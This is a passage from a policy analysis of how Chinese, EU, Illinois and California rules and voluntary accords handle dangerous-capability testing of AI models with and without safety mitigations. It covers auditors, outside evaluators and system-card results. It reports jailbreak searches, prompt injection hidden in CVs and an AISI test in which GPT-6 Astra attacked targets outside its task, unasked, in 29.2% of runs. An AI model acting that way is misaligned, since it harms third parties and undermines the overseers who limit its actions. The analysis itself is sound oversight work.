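|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to content questions | 940 of 1,000 | 940 of 1,000 |
| Forbidden questions refused | 288 of 300 | 288 of 300 |
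| Legitimate questions refused | 9 of 300 | 9 of 300 |
| Correct, usable weapons answers from the helpful-only version | 5 of 100 | 72 of 100 |

Both models pass on the first three rows, and the standard doesn't ask anyone to measure the fourth.

Suppose that each released model complies with 4% of weapons questions, as it did with the forbidden questions in the test, and that compliance doesn't depend on whether the model knows the answer. A user who simply asks gets a correct, dangerous answer 0.2% of the time from Model A and 2.9% of the time from Model B. If someone removes the refusals, the rates rise to 5% and 72%. That difference matters a great deal if the companies publish the weights, as many Chinese developers do.

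Even the 4% is uncertain, because weapons are not one of the 31 risks. A question about nerve gas could count as promoting terrorism or endangering health, but the standard doesn't set a minimum number of such questions. A model might refuse nearly every politically provocative question in the sample and still answer most questions about chemical weapons.

The 90% pass rate for content doesn't distinguish Model A from Model B either. An answer passes if it contains none of the listed risks, so a refusal and a harmless failed attempt can both pass. Model A might pass because it lacks the chemistry knowledge, and Model B because it has that knowledge but refuses to share it.

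### What a pass does establish

The Chinese test still provides information that the other laws don't require. Most unusually, the standard limits how often a model may refuse legitimate questions. The provider must show that the model refuses forbidden questions and still answers legitimate ones, including sensitive questions about Chinese history and politics. Without this limit, a developer could pass any refusal test by making its model refuse everything, and a compliance rate alone wouldn't reveal this.

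The provider also can't choose its own pass mark, although it can under SB 53. Two services that each report a 96% refusal rate have at least met the same minimum, though one may have been tested on harder questions.

The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any further processing. The content test therefore seems to measure the model after refusal training but before a filter removes unsafe answers, which is stricter than testing the finished service. This could expose the kind of weakness SecureBio found behind OpenAI's filters. It still isn't a pre-mitigation test, because the refusal training stays in place.

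Testing the finished service makes sense for most of the listed risks. If the government is worried that a chatbot will give millions of people banned political content or insult an ethnic group, the harm comes from the answer itself, so a model that reliably declines doesn't cause it. It hardly matters whether the model could write the same text with its refusals removed, since people can write such text without help. Chemical weapons are different, because someone who steals or downloads a model may gain from its knowledge an ability they didn't have.

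### Whether China asks for tests without mitigations

TC260-003 told providers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these abilities. The 2025 standard dropped that passage from its requirements.

In September 2025, TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 under the CAC's guidance. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework warns of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and over AI systems themselves. It also describes the framework as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, including that criminals could more easily train malicious ones.

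The framework is not binding. It recommends building a system for AI safety assessment, but neither Sheehan and Singer nor SESEC's summary of the changes, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, mentions testing a model with its mitigations removed.

The framework recommends excluding sensitive data on weapons from training, which should reduce what the model knows instead of teaching it to refuse. A developer would have to test a helpful-only version to confirm that this worked. For open-weight models, the framework proposes only stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from a base model to the products built on it. Sheehan and Singer call this response unsatisfying.

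A later standard could add the missing test. The framework sorts risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on a system's intelligence, its application and the scale of its use. Within ten days of publishing it, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for this grading. To judge a system's "level of intelligence" properly, an assessor would need to know what the model can do when it isn't refusing. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States would. But they also note that China's binding AI rules have so far been driven by control of political content, and that China's evaluation of frontier risks lags behind American work.

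The CAC may be able to ask for more without a new standard. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms during inspections and to give "necessary technical, data, and other supports and assistance". An inspector could argue that this includes access to a less mitigated version of the model, although the text doesn't mention one. Officials couldn't test that version through an ordinary test account, which would show them only what a user sees.

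### Residual risk in the EU's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk systems separately from general-purpose models. A high-risk system is one used for a purpose that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or operating as a safety component in certain products. The company that puts the system on the market, which the Act calls the provider, has the main duties.

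Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then estimate how serious they are in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It must reduce these risks through design where technically feasible, and control those it can't eliminate. It must then judge the remaining, or residual, risk acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

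Suppose a company sells software that screens job applications. In early tests, the software wrongly rejects 12% of qualified applicants over 55 and 4% of younger ones. The company rebalances the training data and has a recruiter review every rejection, which lowers the rate for older applicants to 5% and leaves the rate for younger ones unchanged. The remaining wrongful rejections are part of the residual risk. The Act doesn't say what rate is acceptable, so the company has to justify its own judgment.

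This process can produce results from before and after mitigation, since the provider has to estimate a risk before deciding how to reduce it, but both results concern the same harm in the same use. If the screening software runs on a large language model, Article 9 gives the company no clear reason to check whether that model could help someone make a nerve agent. Recruiters are unlikely to use the software for that, and the article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate technical information.

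The tests must use metrics and thresholds that the provider defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. Article 15 also requires the system to withstand attempts to exploit its weaknesses, such as inputs designed to cause errors. For the screening software, a robustness test might check whether applicants can raise their scores by hiding instructions in a CV, but it wouldn't need to check whether someone could extract dangerous chemistry information from the underlying model.

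### Test records and postponed dates

The provider must record its testing in a technical file before the system goes on the market. Under Annex IV of the Act, this file describes the test procedures, the data and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory effects. It also includes test logs and reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons", and a description of the risk management process.

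The provider must keep the file for ten years and give it to the authorities on request. Businesses that use the system receive instructions covering its accuracy and foreseeable risks, but the public has no general right to see the test reports. These record-keeping rules are stricter than those SB 53 imposes on frontier developers, though the records may contain nothing about what the model can do without mitigations.

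The EU's high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

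### Why the rules stop at intended use

The high-risk rules follow the approach of EU product safety law, where a manufacturer shows that a product is safe for its stated purpose and for the ways people can be expected to misuse it. This approach works well when the danger depends on the application. The same language model could cause little harm in a tool that drafts advertisements but a great deal in one that ranks job applicants. Testing the model alone would not reveal this difference.

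Testing the finished service works less well for abilities that a model has wherever it is used. The provider of a high-risk system often rents its model through another company's API and can't switch off the model's refusals. The Act therefore leaves those abilities to the separate duties for general-purpose models, which require evaluation only when a model carries systemic risk. The developer of a smaller model outside that category may never have to test it for dangerous abilities, even when another company has carefully tested hiring software built on it.

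## Audits, outside evaluators and government inspection

Under most of the laws covered so far, the company that built a model also tests it and writes the report. Outsiders can check that work by auditing whether the company followed its own rules, by testing the model themselves, or by using a government's legal power to demand documents and access.

Illinois now requires yearly audits, but the auditor has a clear right only to the company's records. The EU's Code of Practice provides for outside evaluators to get the version of a model with the fewest mitigations, with some exceptions. The EU's AI Act lets officials request access to a model but doesn't specify which version. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models with some mitigations switched off, but only because the developers agreed.

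### What each check can find

Suppose the developer in the earlier example makes its helpful-only version badly, so it still refuses a third of dangerous requests. The model's true score without mitigations is 72%, but the test gives only 48%. The developer's framework treats any score above 50% as dangerous, so the developer concludes that the model is safe enough to release with light mitigations.

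An auditor would compare the company's records with its framework. The auditor could find that the company had complied, because it tested a helpful-only version as promised and applied its threshold correctly. A careful auditor might notice the refusals in the transcripts, but the framework may not limit how often a helpful-only version can refuse.

An outside evaluator testing the same version would run into the refusals. The evaluator could remove them by fine-tuning or ask for a version without them, and would then get a score closer to 72%. But an evaluator who sees only the model can't tell whether managers ignored an earlier warning or raised the threshold a week before launch.

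A government inspector could find both problems if the law gave officials access to the company's files and model. The company would risk a penalty if it refused. However, the inspector would need enough skilled staff to run the tests and somewhere safe to run them.

### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law made Illinois the third state to regulate frontier developers, after California and New York, and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

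The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mostly follows SB 53. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds, and it requires a frontier AI framework to cover the same ten topics. Like SB 53, it doesn't require testing models both with and without mitigations.

The Illinois law adds a few disclosure duties, including a requirement that large developers provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This format would help researchers compare scores across companies, but a company can still summarise its results in a sentence without giving any scores.

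From 2027, large developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but not its tests. The agency can fine a company $1,000 for each day the statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information.

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The duty to publish a framework also starts in 2028. Developers must publish transparency reports from 2027, but the risk summaries in those reports cover only assessments made under a framework. A developer might therefore argue that Illinois does not require risk summaries in 2027. The argument would gain it little, because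 California already requires both frameworks and transparency reports.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires a third-party audit of the developer's compliance with section 10, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, misleading statements and redactions. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) incorrectly describes these as audits "of AI models".

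Section 10 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so the auditor has to check that a company ran any test it promised to run on a helpful-only version. If the framework includes no such test, the auditor has little basis for objecting that the company tested only the finished product.

The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor a stronger reason to look at the results themselves. If the company has announced that its model can't help anyone make a chemical weapon, the auditor can't judge that claim without knowing about the 72%. The auditor also has to compare the risk summaries in the transparency report with the underlying assessments to tell whether the summaries are accurate.

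The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking, to protect its secrets or public safety. These restrictions are reasonable for a file of working jailbreaks, but they would make it hard for an auditor to analyse thousands of model answers.

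The law doesn't specify whether "materials" include the model. Its rules on note-taking, copying and removal suggest that legislators had mainly documents in mind. An auditor could argue that it needed a few hours with the helpful-only version to check a disputed claim. The developer could reply that the audit concerned its compliance and that the records were sufficient.

### Whether the auditor has to repeat a test

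SB 315 requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it doesn't require the auditor to repeat any test. One accepted method in financial auditing is reperformance, where the auditor independently carries out a procedure that the company says it has already done. An auditor of a frontier developer could do the same with a sample of test questions, but there is no comparable body of practice yet on when an auditor should do so.

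Like SB 53, the Illinois law does not impose a general duty on developers to keep test results. A developer must keep the unredacted audit report while a model is deployed and for five years afterward, but it could discard the test logs before the auditor arrived, making even a review of documents difficult. Companies still have a practical reason to keep the logs, because an auditor who found no evidence of a promised test would have trouble certifying that it took place.

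The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10;
- any material departures from the rules, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls;
- the people who took part, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them;
- the audit's methodology and "the nature of the information reviewed".

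The last item may be the most useful to outsiders because it should show whether the auditor read the test results, repeated any of the tests or relied on the company's summaries. Two companies could both receive a favourable finding after audits of very different depth.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. The audits do verify whether a company followed its framework. But if a company tests its model badly in a way its framework permits, auditors may confirm that it complied without correcting the score.

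### Who chooses the auditor and who reads the report

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the payment depend on the findings. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. The financial rules exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to avoid a harsh report.

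Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state agency and the attorney general. Either can request access to the report, but the law allows the developer to redact that version too. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the full audit report.

Illinois's public records law exempts any unredacted audit report that officials have, so legislators must have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through an investigation. The exemption also covers the auditor's notes and working papers. Those papers might include the 72% figure, but SB 315 doesn't require anyone to send them to the state.

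The company can redact the report only on the same grounds that SB 53 allows. A finding that it skipped a promised test would rarely fit those grounds, so the company would usually have to publish evidence that it had broken its own framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the framework and up to $3 million for each later one. The same maximums apply to a developer that fails to get an audit.

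Audits are yearly and don't have to come before a launch. A developer could release a model in February, replace it in the autumn and receive the auditor's report on both the following January. A yearly audit works well for checking a company's procedures, but it is too slow to stop the release of a dangerous model.

The Illinois agency can accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own rules if the federal law meets several conditions. Among other things, the law must be at least as strict on incident reporting and require independent audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". Such an audit would be closer to a review of the tests than the compliance audit that SB 315 requires.

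### California's verifiers and auditors

California enacted two laws on outside checks of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 covers organisations that assess AI systems and models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an outside assessor or auditor. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step towards the infrastructure for future audit requirements, and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

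SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to take steps to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", according to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). These organisations must have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. The agency must also convene working groups on standards and report the groups' findings to the legislature. Each organisation will report once a year, starting at least 12 months after the agency designates it.

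The agency could use this process to encourage testing before and after mitigation. For example, it might decide that an organisation testing only finished products hasn't shown enough expertise in assessing weapons risks. But a developer that disliked this approach could choose not to hire a verifier.

The original SB 813 would have given developers a reason to have their models certified. The attorney general would have authorised private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify models and to withdraw certificates from those that fell short. Each body would have needed a plan for risks including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and the theft or escape of a model. If someone sued the developer of a certified model for injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise.

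This incentive could have misfired if a body had certified models after testing only their mitigated versions. A developer might then have used the certificate to defend itself after someone stole the weights and removed the refusals, even though nobody had tested for that danger. Legislators dropped both the certificates and the presumption.

A later draft called for a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for AI auditors. The California State Assembly's *SB 813* analysis describes the advanced standard as covering the safety, security and robustness of a model "in operation". That wording fits a test of the model as customers use it, and an auditor would have had to read it broadly to include a helpful-only version. The digest of the final law mentions neither standard and leaves the subject to the working groups.

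As enacted, AB 1405 sets standards for AI auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to MLex. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* describes an earlier version that banned conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure and created a system for reporting misconduct. The July 2025 version set minimum standards for AI audits carried out under any state statute, according to the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025). SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so under that version the standards would not apply to audits of frontier developers until California passed another law requiring them.

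### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported.

The accord is not legally enforceable. Illinois law specifies what an auditor may see, what the report must contain and what happens if the company has no audit. Under a voluntary promise, a company and its auditor can largely decide these things between themselves. They could agree that the auditor would examine results from a helpful-only version of the model, or that the audit would cover only whether the right committees had met.

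### Outside evaluators before launch in the EU

The EU's Code of Practice goes further than Illinois by bringing outsiders into the testing itself. Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test a model before launch, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators work to the same standards of rigour and elicitation as the company's staff.

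They are also entitled to the same access, "as appropriate", to the version with the fewest mitigations, the model's internal calculations and its written reasoning. A developer would have trouble denying that a test of whether the model could help someone make a weapon needs the least mitigated version.

An independent evaluator must be independent of the company in its finances, operations and management. It must also have expertise in the risk it is testing and adequate information security. If it needs access to confidential information, it must have an agreement to protect that information. The company may not store or analyse the evaluator's prompts or the model's answers without permission, because it could otherwise learn the test questions and train the model to do well on them.

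The exemption from outside evaluation for "similarly safe or safer" models applies separately to each risk, so a new model might need outside tests for hacking but not for biological weapons. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the work it skipped.

The developer is also excused if it searches for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. The Code's example of a suitable search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

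This second exemption is understandable, since few organisations can test a frontier model for weapons risks and keep it secure. But a company could qualify for it by setting demanding conditions or offering poor terms. The Code partly guards against this by requiring the company to start its search early and to explain in its Model Report why it qualified for an exemption.

When outside evaluators take part, the Model Report must describe the access and resources they received, unless the evaluators send this information directly to the AI Office. Either way, officials can learn whether an evaluator had a helpful-only version of the model or only the public product. The company must also include any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and explain whether their findings influenced its decision to proceed.

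### Access after launch

Measure 3.5 of the Code applies after a model goes on the market. To help monitor the model's risks, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its most capable public version, that version's written reasoning and the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations.

| | Before launch (Appendix 3.5) | After launch (Measure 3.5) |
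|---|---|---|
| Access to the version with the fewest mitigations | "As appropriate" | Required |
| Exemption for a similarly safe or safer model | Yes | Yes |
| Exemption if the developer can't find evaluators | Yes | No |
| Where the results go | Available reports go to the AI Office | Evaluators can publish, subject to conditions |

The duty after launch is firmer because it requires access to the unmitigated version, not just "appropriate" access. But a developer with no helpful-only version could meet it by providing the finished model with its filters switched off.

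A signatory can set different selection criteria, security rules and numbers of evaluators for each version. It might let 30 groups study the public model and only two study the unmitigated one. This is sensible for safety, given the break-ins described earlier, but the word "adequate" also lets a reluctant company keep the number of groups studying the unmitigated model very small. Evaluators could also work on the company's premises or hardware, so the company wouldn't have to send them the weights.

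The Code forbids signatories from retaliating, legally or technically, against evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

Under that procedure, the company can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. It can ask for longer in exceptional cases, for example if the findings would materially increase the risk. If an outside group found that a model without mitigations answers 72% of dangerous weapons requests correctly, it could therefore publish the figure about six weeks after telling the company. SB 53 doesn't give anyone outside the company a comparable right.

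These provisions bind only companies that signed the Code, and Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't itself mention independent evaluators.

### Inspection under the AI Act

Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act apply whether or not a company signed the Code. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents a developer must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Its request must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before the Commission sends a request, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

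The Commission could use Article 91 to ask which versions of a model a company had tested, what each scored and which mitigations were active. If the company had never tested an unmitigated version, it would have to say so. But a power to request information doesn't clearly allow the Commission to make the company create and test a helpful-only model.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do so in two situations:

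- The information obtained under Article 91 isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying.
- The Office wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can request access to the model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can fine a company that doesn't provide access.

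The article doesn't mention a version without mitigations, so a developer might offer ordinary API access and argue that this is the model it sells in Europe. If the Office were investigating what someone could do with stolen weights, it could reasonably reply that it can't measure this through a product that refuses its questions. The words "further appropriate technical means" are also broad enough to cover access to the weights, which would let the Office remove the refusals itself. S. 2938 avoids part of this argument by naming the weights among the things the US Department of Energy could request.

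Article 92 also requires the Commission to adopt implementing acts (detailed rules made under a statute) on how evaluations work and how it chooses outside experts. These rules could state that access includes a model's least mitigated version and specify how the Office must contain it. They would give developers clearer notice than a dispute over one model would, and would apply to companies that never signed the Code.

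The Commission has used its power to demand information, but its requests in August and November 2026 relied on the companies' answers, and the AI Office did not test a model for any of them. The planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could give the Office a reason to test one.

### Government testing by agreement

AISI has no power comparable to that in Article 92, but developers have given it access to models with some of their mitigations switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), AISI received GPT-6 Astra before its release and tested it in 2026 with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers turned off.

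In a supply-chain attack, the attacker compromises software that other organisations rely on in order to reach them. In AISI's simulation, Astra carried out such an attack on targets outside its assigned task, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

The published rates are more informative than a statement that the risk is acceptable, and they come from a body that doesn't sell the model. They also measure what a model does without being asked, which the usual compliance rate doesn't. Readers would need the same test with OpenAI's classifiers on to learn how much the classifiers reduce the danger. Refusal training remains when the classifiers are off, so results from a test without them may still understate what a helpful-only version would do.

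No UK law required OpenAI to provide the model or switch off the classifiers, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives outside testers a right to that kind of access.

AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also relies on agreements with developers, and the June 2026 executive order left early access voluntary. A government tester that depends on developers' consent has some reason to avoid upsetting them, because a developer unhappy with a report could offer less access to its next model.

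Consent also has advantages, because a cooperating company can explain how its filters work and replace a faulty test version, much as OpenAI supplied SecureBio with an updated variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. An inspector could demand access under Article 92, but a developer that gave only what the law required could make the work much slower.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

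A regulator can't enforce these promises as it could a duty to admit inspectors. Their value depends on the terms each company agrees with its evaluators. An embedded evaluator who can use the helpful-only version, see the company's own results and publish disagreements would have much of an auditor's knowledge as well as an evaluator's access. An evaluator who can attend meetings but needs permission to publish would add much less.

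Evaluators working inside the company could help most with tests that are dangerous to run. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had left its monitors off during evaluations of models with reduced refusals. An evaluator on site could ask before a test began whether the monitors were on, while an Illinois auditor might discover such a lapse months later and the AI Office might read about it in an incident report.

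## What developers publish about mitigated and unmitigated models

Evaluators working inside a company can see results that it doesn't publish. Everyone else depends mainly on system cards, which can also serve as transparency reports under SB 53. In early 2025, only one of six large developers had published test results both with and without mitigations. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both publishing some results of each kind. But the two kinds usually come from different tests, so readers can seldom tell how much the mitigations achieve. There is little evidence that the new laws caused the improvement.

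### The survey of early 2025

For their position paper, Bowen and colleagues reviewed what six companies had published about the dangerous abilities of their leading models:

| Company and model | Tested without mitigations | Tested with mitigations | What the company published |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes | Scores and methods for weapons tests |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, on a "low-refusal" version | No | Whether the model had crossed a threshold |
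| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes | A remark that refusals had increased, with no rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear | One sentence on weapons risks |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No | No safety evaluation |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2 | No | Briefly, on crime, fraud, pornography and privacy | A low compliance rate |

Meta said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". A model can produce this result because it knows too little chemistry or because it refuses the testers' questions, and Meta didn't say which version of the model was tested. Anthropic said it had tested a "low-refusal" version but didn't define the term, so readers couldn't tell how many refusals had lowered the score.

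Google's results had a different problem, because it had tested only a version of Gemini 1.5 that its customers could change. At the time, customers of its Vertex AI cloud service could fine-tune the model on any data they liked, which made it easy to remove the refusals.

Two outside testers, METR and the UK's AISI, had worked mainly with mitigated models. METR had evaluated four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and AISI had published anonymised results for four leading models. Bowen and colleagues thought this might be because companies gave the testers no access to unmitigated versions.

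The survey is a close reading of a few documents, not a scored comparison. It covers one or two models per company and omits xAI. But the differences between companies are large enough that a more formal method would probably produce the same ranking, with OpenAI well ahead and DeepSeek last.

### Newer cards from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic were the only two companies in the survey that had clearly tested a model without mitigations, so their later cards can't show whether the others have caught up. They do show what the more open developers now publish:

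| Card and risk | Ability | With mitigations | Under attack | Form of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, biology | Scores adjusted for refusals; a helpful-only version in most tests for the highest risk level | Rates of safe answers and refusals | Jailbreaks against the model alone and against the full system | Scores and numerical thresholds |
| GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity | Scores on tests of breaking into software | Share of tasks completed with ordinary and with vetted access | Jailbreaks against the model alone and against the full system | Scores, and a threshold described in words |
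| GPT-6.2 Astra, cybersecurity | Success in 53.5% of attempts on one test | Stricter default refusals than GPT-6 Astra | Weaker resistance to jailbreaks than GPT-6 Astra in early tests | Scores and a risk level |
| Claude Opus 5, influence campaigns | Helpful-only version well below the level needed to run one on its own | Fully trained version refused | Separate tests of prompt injection | A conclusion in the card's summary |

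Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a web page or document so that a model reading it will follow them. Tests for it measure whether an outsider can hijack the model, not whether a user can persuade it to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

The last row comes closest to the comparison that Bowen and colleagues wanted, although it covers influence campaigns rather than biology or hacking. Anthropic tested whether two versions of Claude Opus 5 could run such a campaign online. The helpful-only version couldn't do it alone, and the fully trained version refused to try. Removing the refusals therefore wouldn't make the model capable of running a campaign alone, at least as far as Anthropic's testers could draw out its abilities.

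The phrase "with mitigations" has also become less precise since 2025, because companies now sell one model with different levels of mitigation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms, of which Fable is for general use and has extra mitigations that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The November successors to Fable and Mythos follow the same pattern, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass its verification programmes and to some business customers, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A system card for such a pair needs a separate compliance rate for each form of the model.

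Anthropic also says Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. The filters could have become more accurate or just more lenient. To tell which, a reader would also need to know how the share of dangerous requests blocked changed.

### Hacking ability in the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has enough detail to follow one dangerous ability, writing exploits, from the model to the finished service. Exploits are programs that use a flaw in software to take control of it.

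OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model gets five attempts at each flaw and receives full credit if any attempt lets it run any code. Astra scored 100%, so refusals can't have lowered its score.

The score may still overstate Astra's ability. OpenAI warns that the model's training data probably included information about some of the flaws. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports from a later card that the model succeeded in 31.5% of attempts on a newer set of flaws, which were disclosed after its training data ended. Some of the gap comes from the scoring. A model that succeeds 31.5% of the time on every flaw would succeed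 at least once in five attempts on about 85% of them.

The clearest evidence on the mitigations comes from OpenAI's test of whether its refusals get in the way of legitimate security work. OpenAI compared ordinary access to Astra with Daybreak Blue, a less restricted form of access for verified security professionals. One group of tasks required a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates a flaw is real. The model completed 2.4% of these tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue.

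Daybreak Blue keeps some mitigations, so a model with none might complete anywhere from 92% to 100% of the tasks. The ordinary mitigations therefore reduce the completion rate by 90 to 98 percentage points. Few published results give such a narrow range for the effect of mitigations. But this range applies to people who openly ask for help with defensive work, and an attacker would word the request differently.

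OpenAI also tested whether attackers could get the ability back. It tried previously reported jailbreaks on the mitigated model and used ExploitBench to check whether the answers worked. Neither these jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them led to a qualifying exploit. OpenAI then searched for new techniques, found jailbreaks that did get the model to help develop exploits, and added mitigations against them. Four private companies also attacked the system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

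A reader can conclude from this that the old jailbreaks had stopped working by launch and that a well-equipped team could still find new ones. OpenAI doesn't report how often the new jailbreaks worked or how good the resulting exploits were, so a reader can't estimate the harm from the next jailbreak.

OpenAI partly describes the effort involved. One part of its automated search used computing equal to about 200,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip. The search tools also had access to the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safety policies, which outsiders can't see. An attacker without that access might need more time, or might succeed sooner by chance.

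The hypothetical developer in the earlier example had three success rates for its model: without mitigations, in ordinary use, and under attack. For exploits, the Astra card provides rough equivalents of the first two but not of the rate under attack, which matters most for a model that OpenAI places at its Critical level for cybersecurity.

These results also go out of date quickly. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in 53.5% of attempts on the newer set of flaws. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that it "adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests" after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well. Infobae reports that OpenAI accepted that this made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Someone who read only the ability score would know that the model had become more dangerous,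 but not that one of its protections had weakened.

### How refusals distort biology scores

The biology tests in the GPT-6 Astra card show how much a score can depend on the treatment of refusals. OpenAI used four tests to judge whether the model had reached its High level, at which it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The tested version refused some of the questions. OpenAI therefore published two scores for each test, one that counts a refusal as a wrong answer and one that counts it as a correct answer:

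| Test | Questions | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals count as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 322 | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 108 | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 60 | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

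The choice of score decides whether the model crosses the threshold on the third test, but makes no difference on three others. The two percentages for the third test correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and six wrong answers. To reach 80%, the model needs 48 correct answers, so it would have to answer ten of the 16 refused questions correctly. If it guessed among the four choices on all 16, it would get about four right and score about 70%.

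SecureBio, which tested the model independently, leaves refused questions out of its calculations. On this test, its method would give 38 correct answers out of 44, or 86%. The same 60 responses can therefore score 63%, 86% or 90%, and all three scores are legitimate as long as the reader knows which method the developer used.

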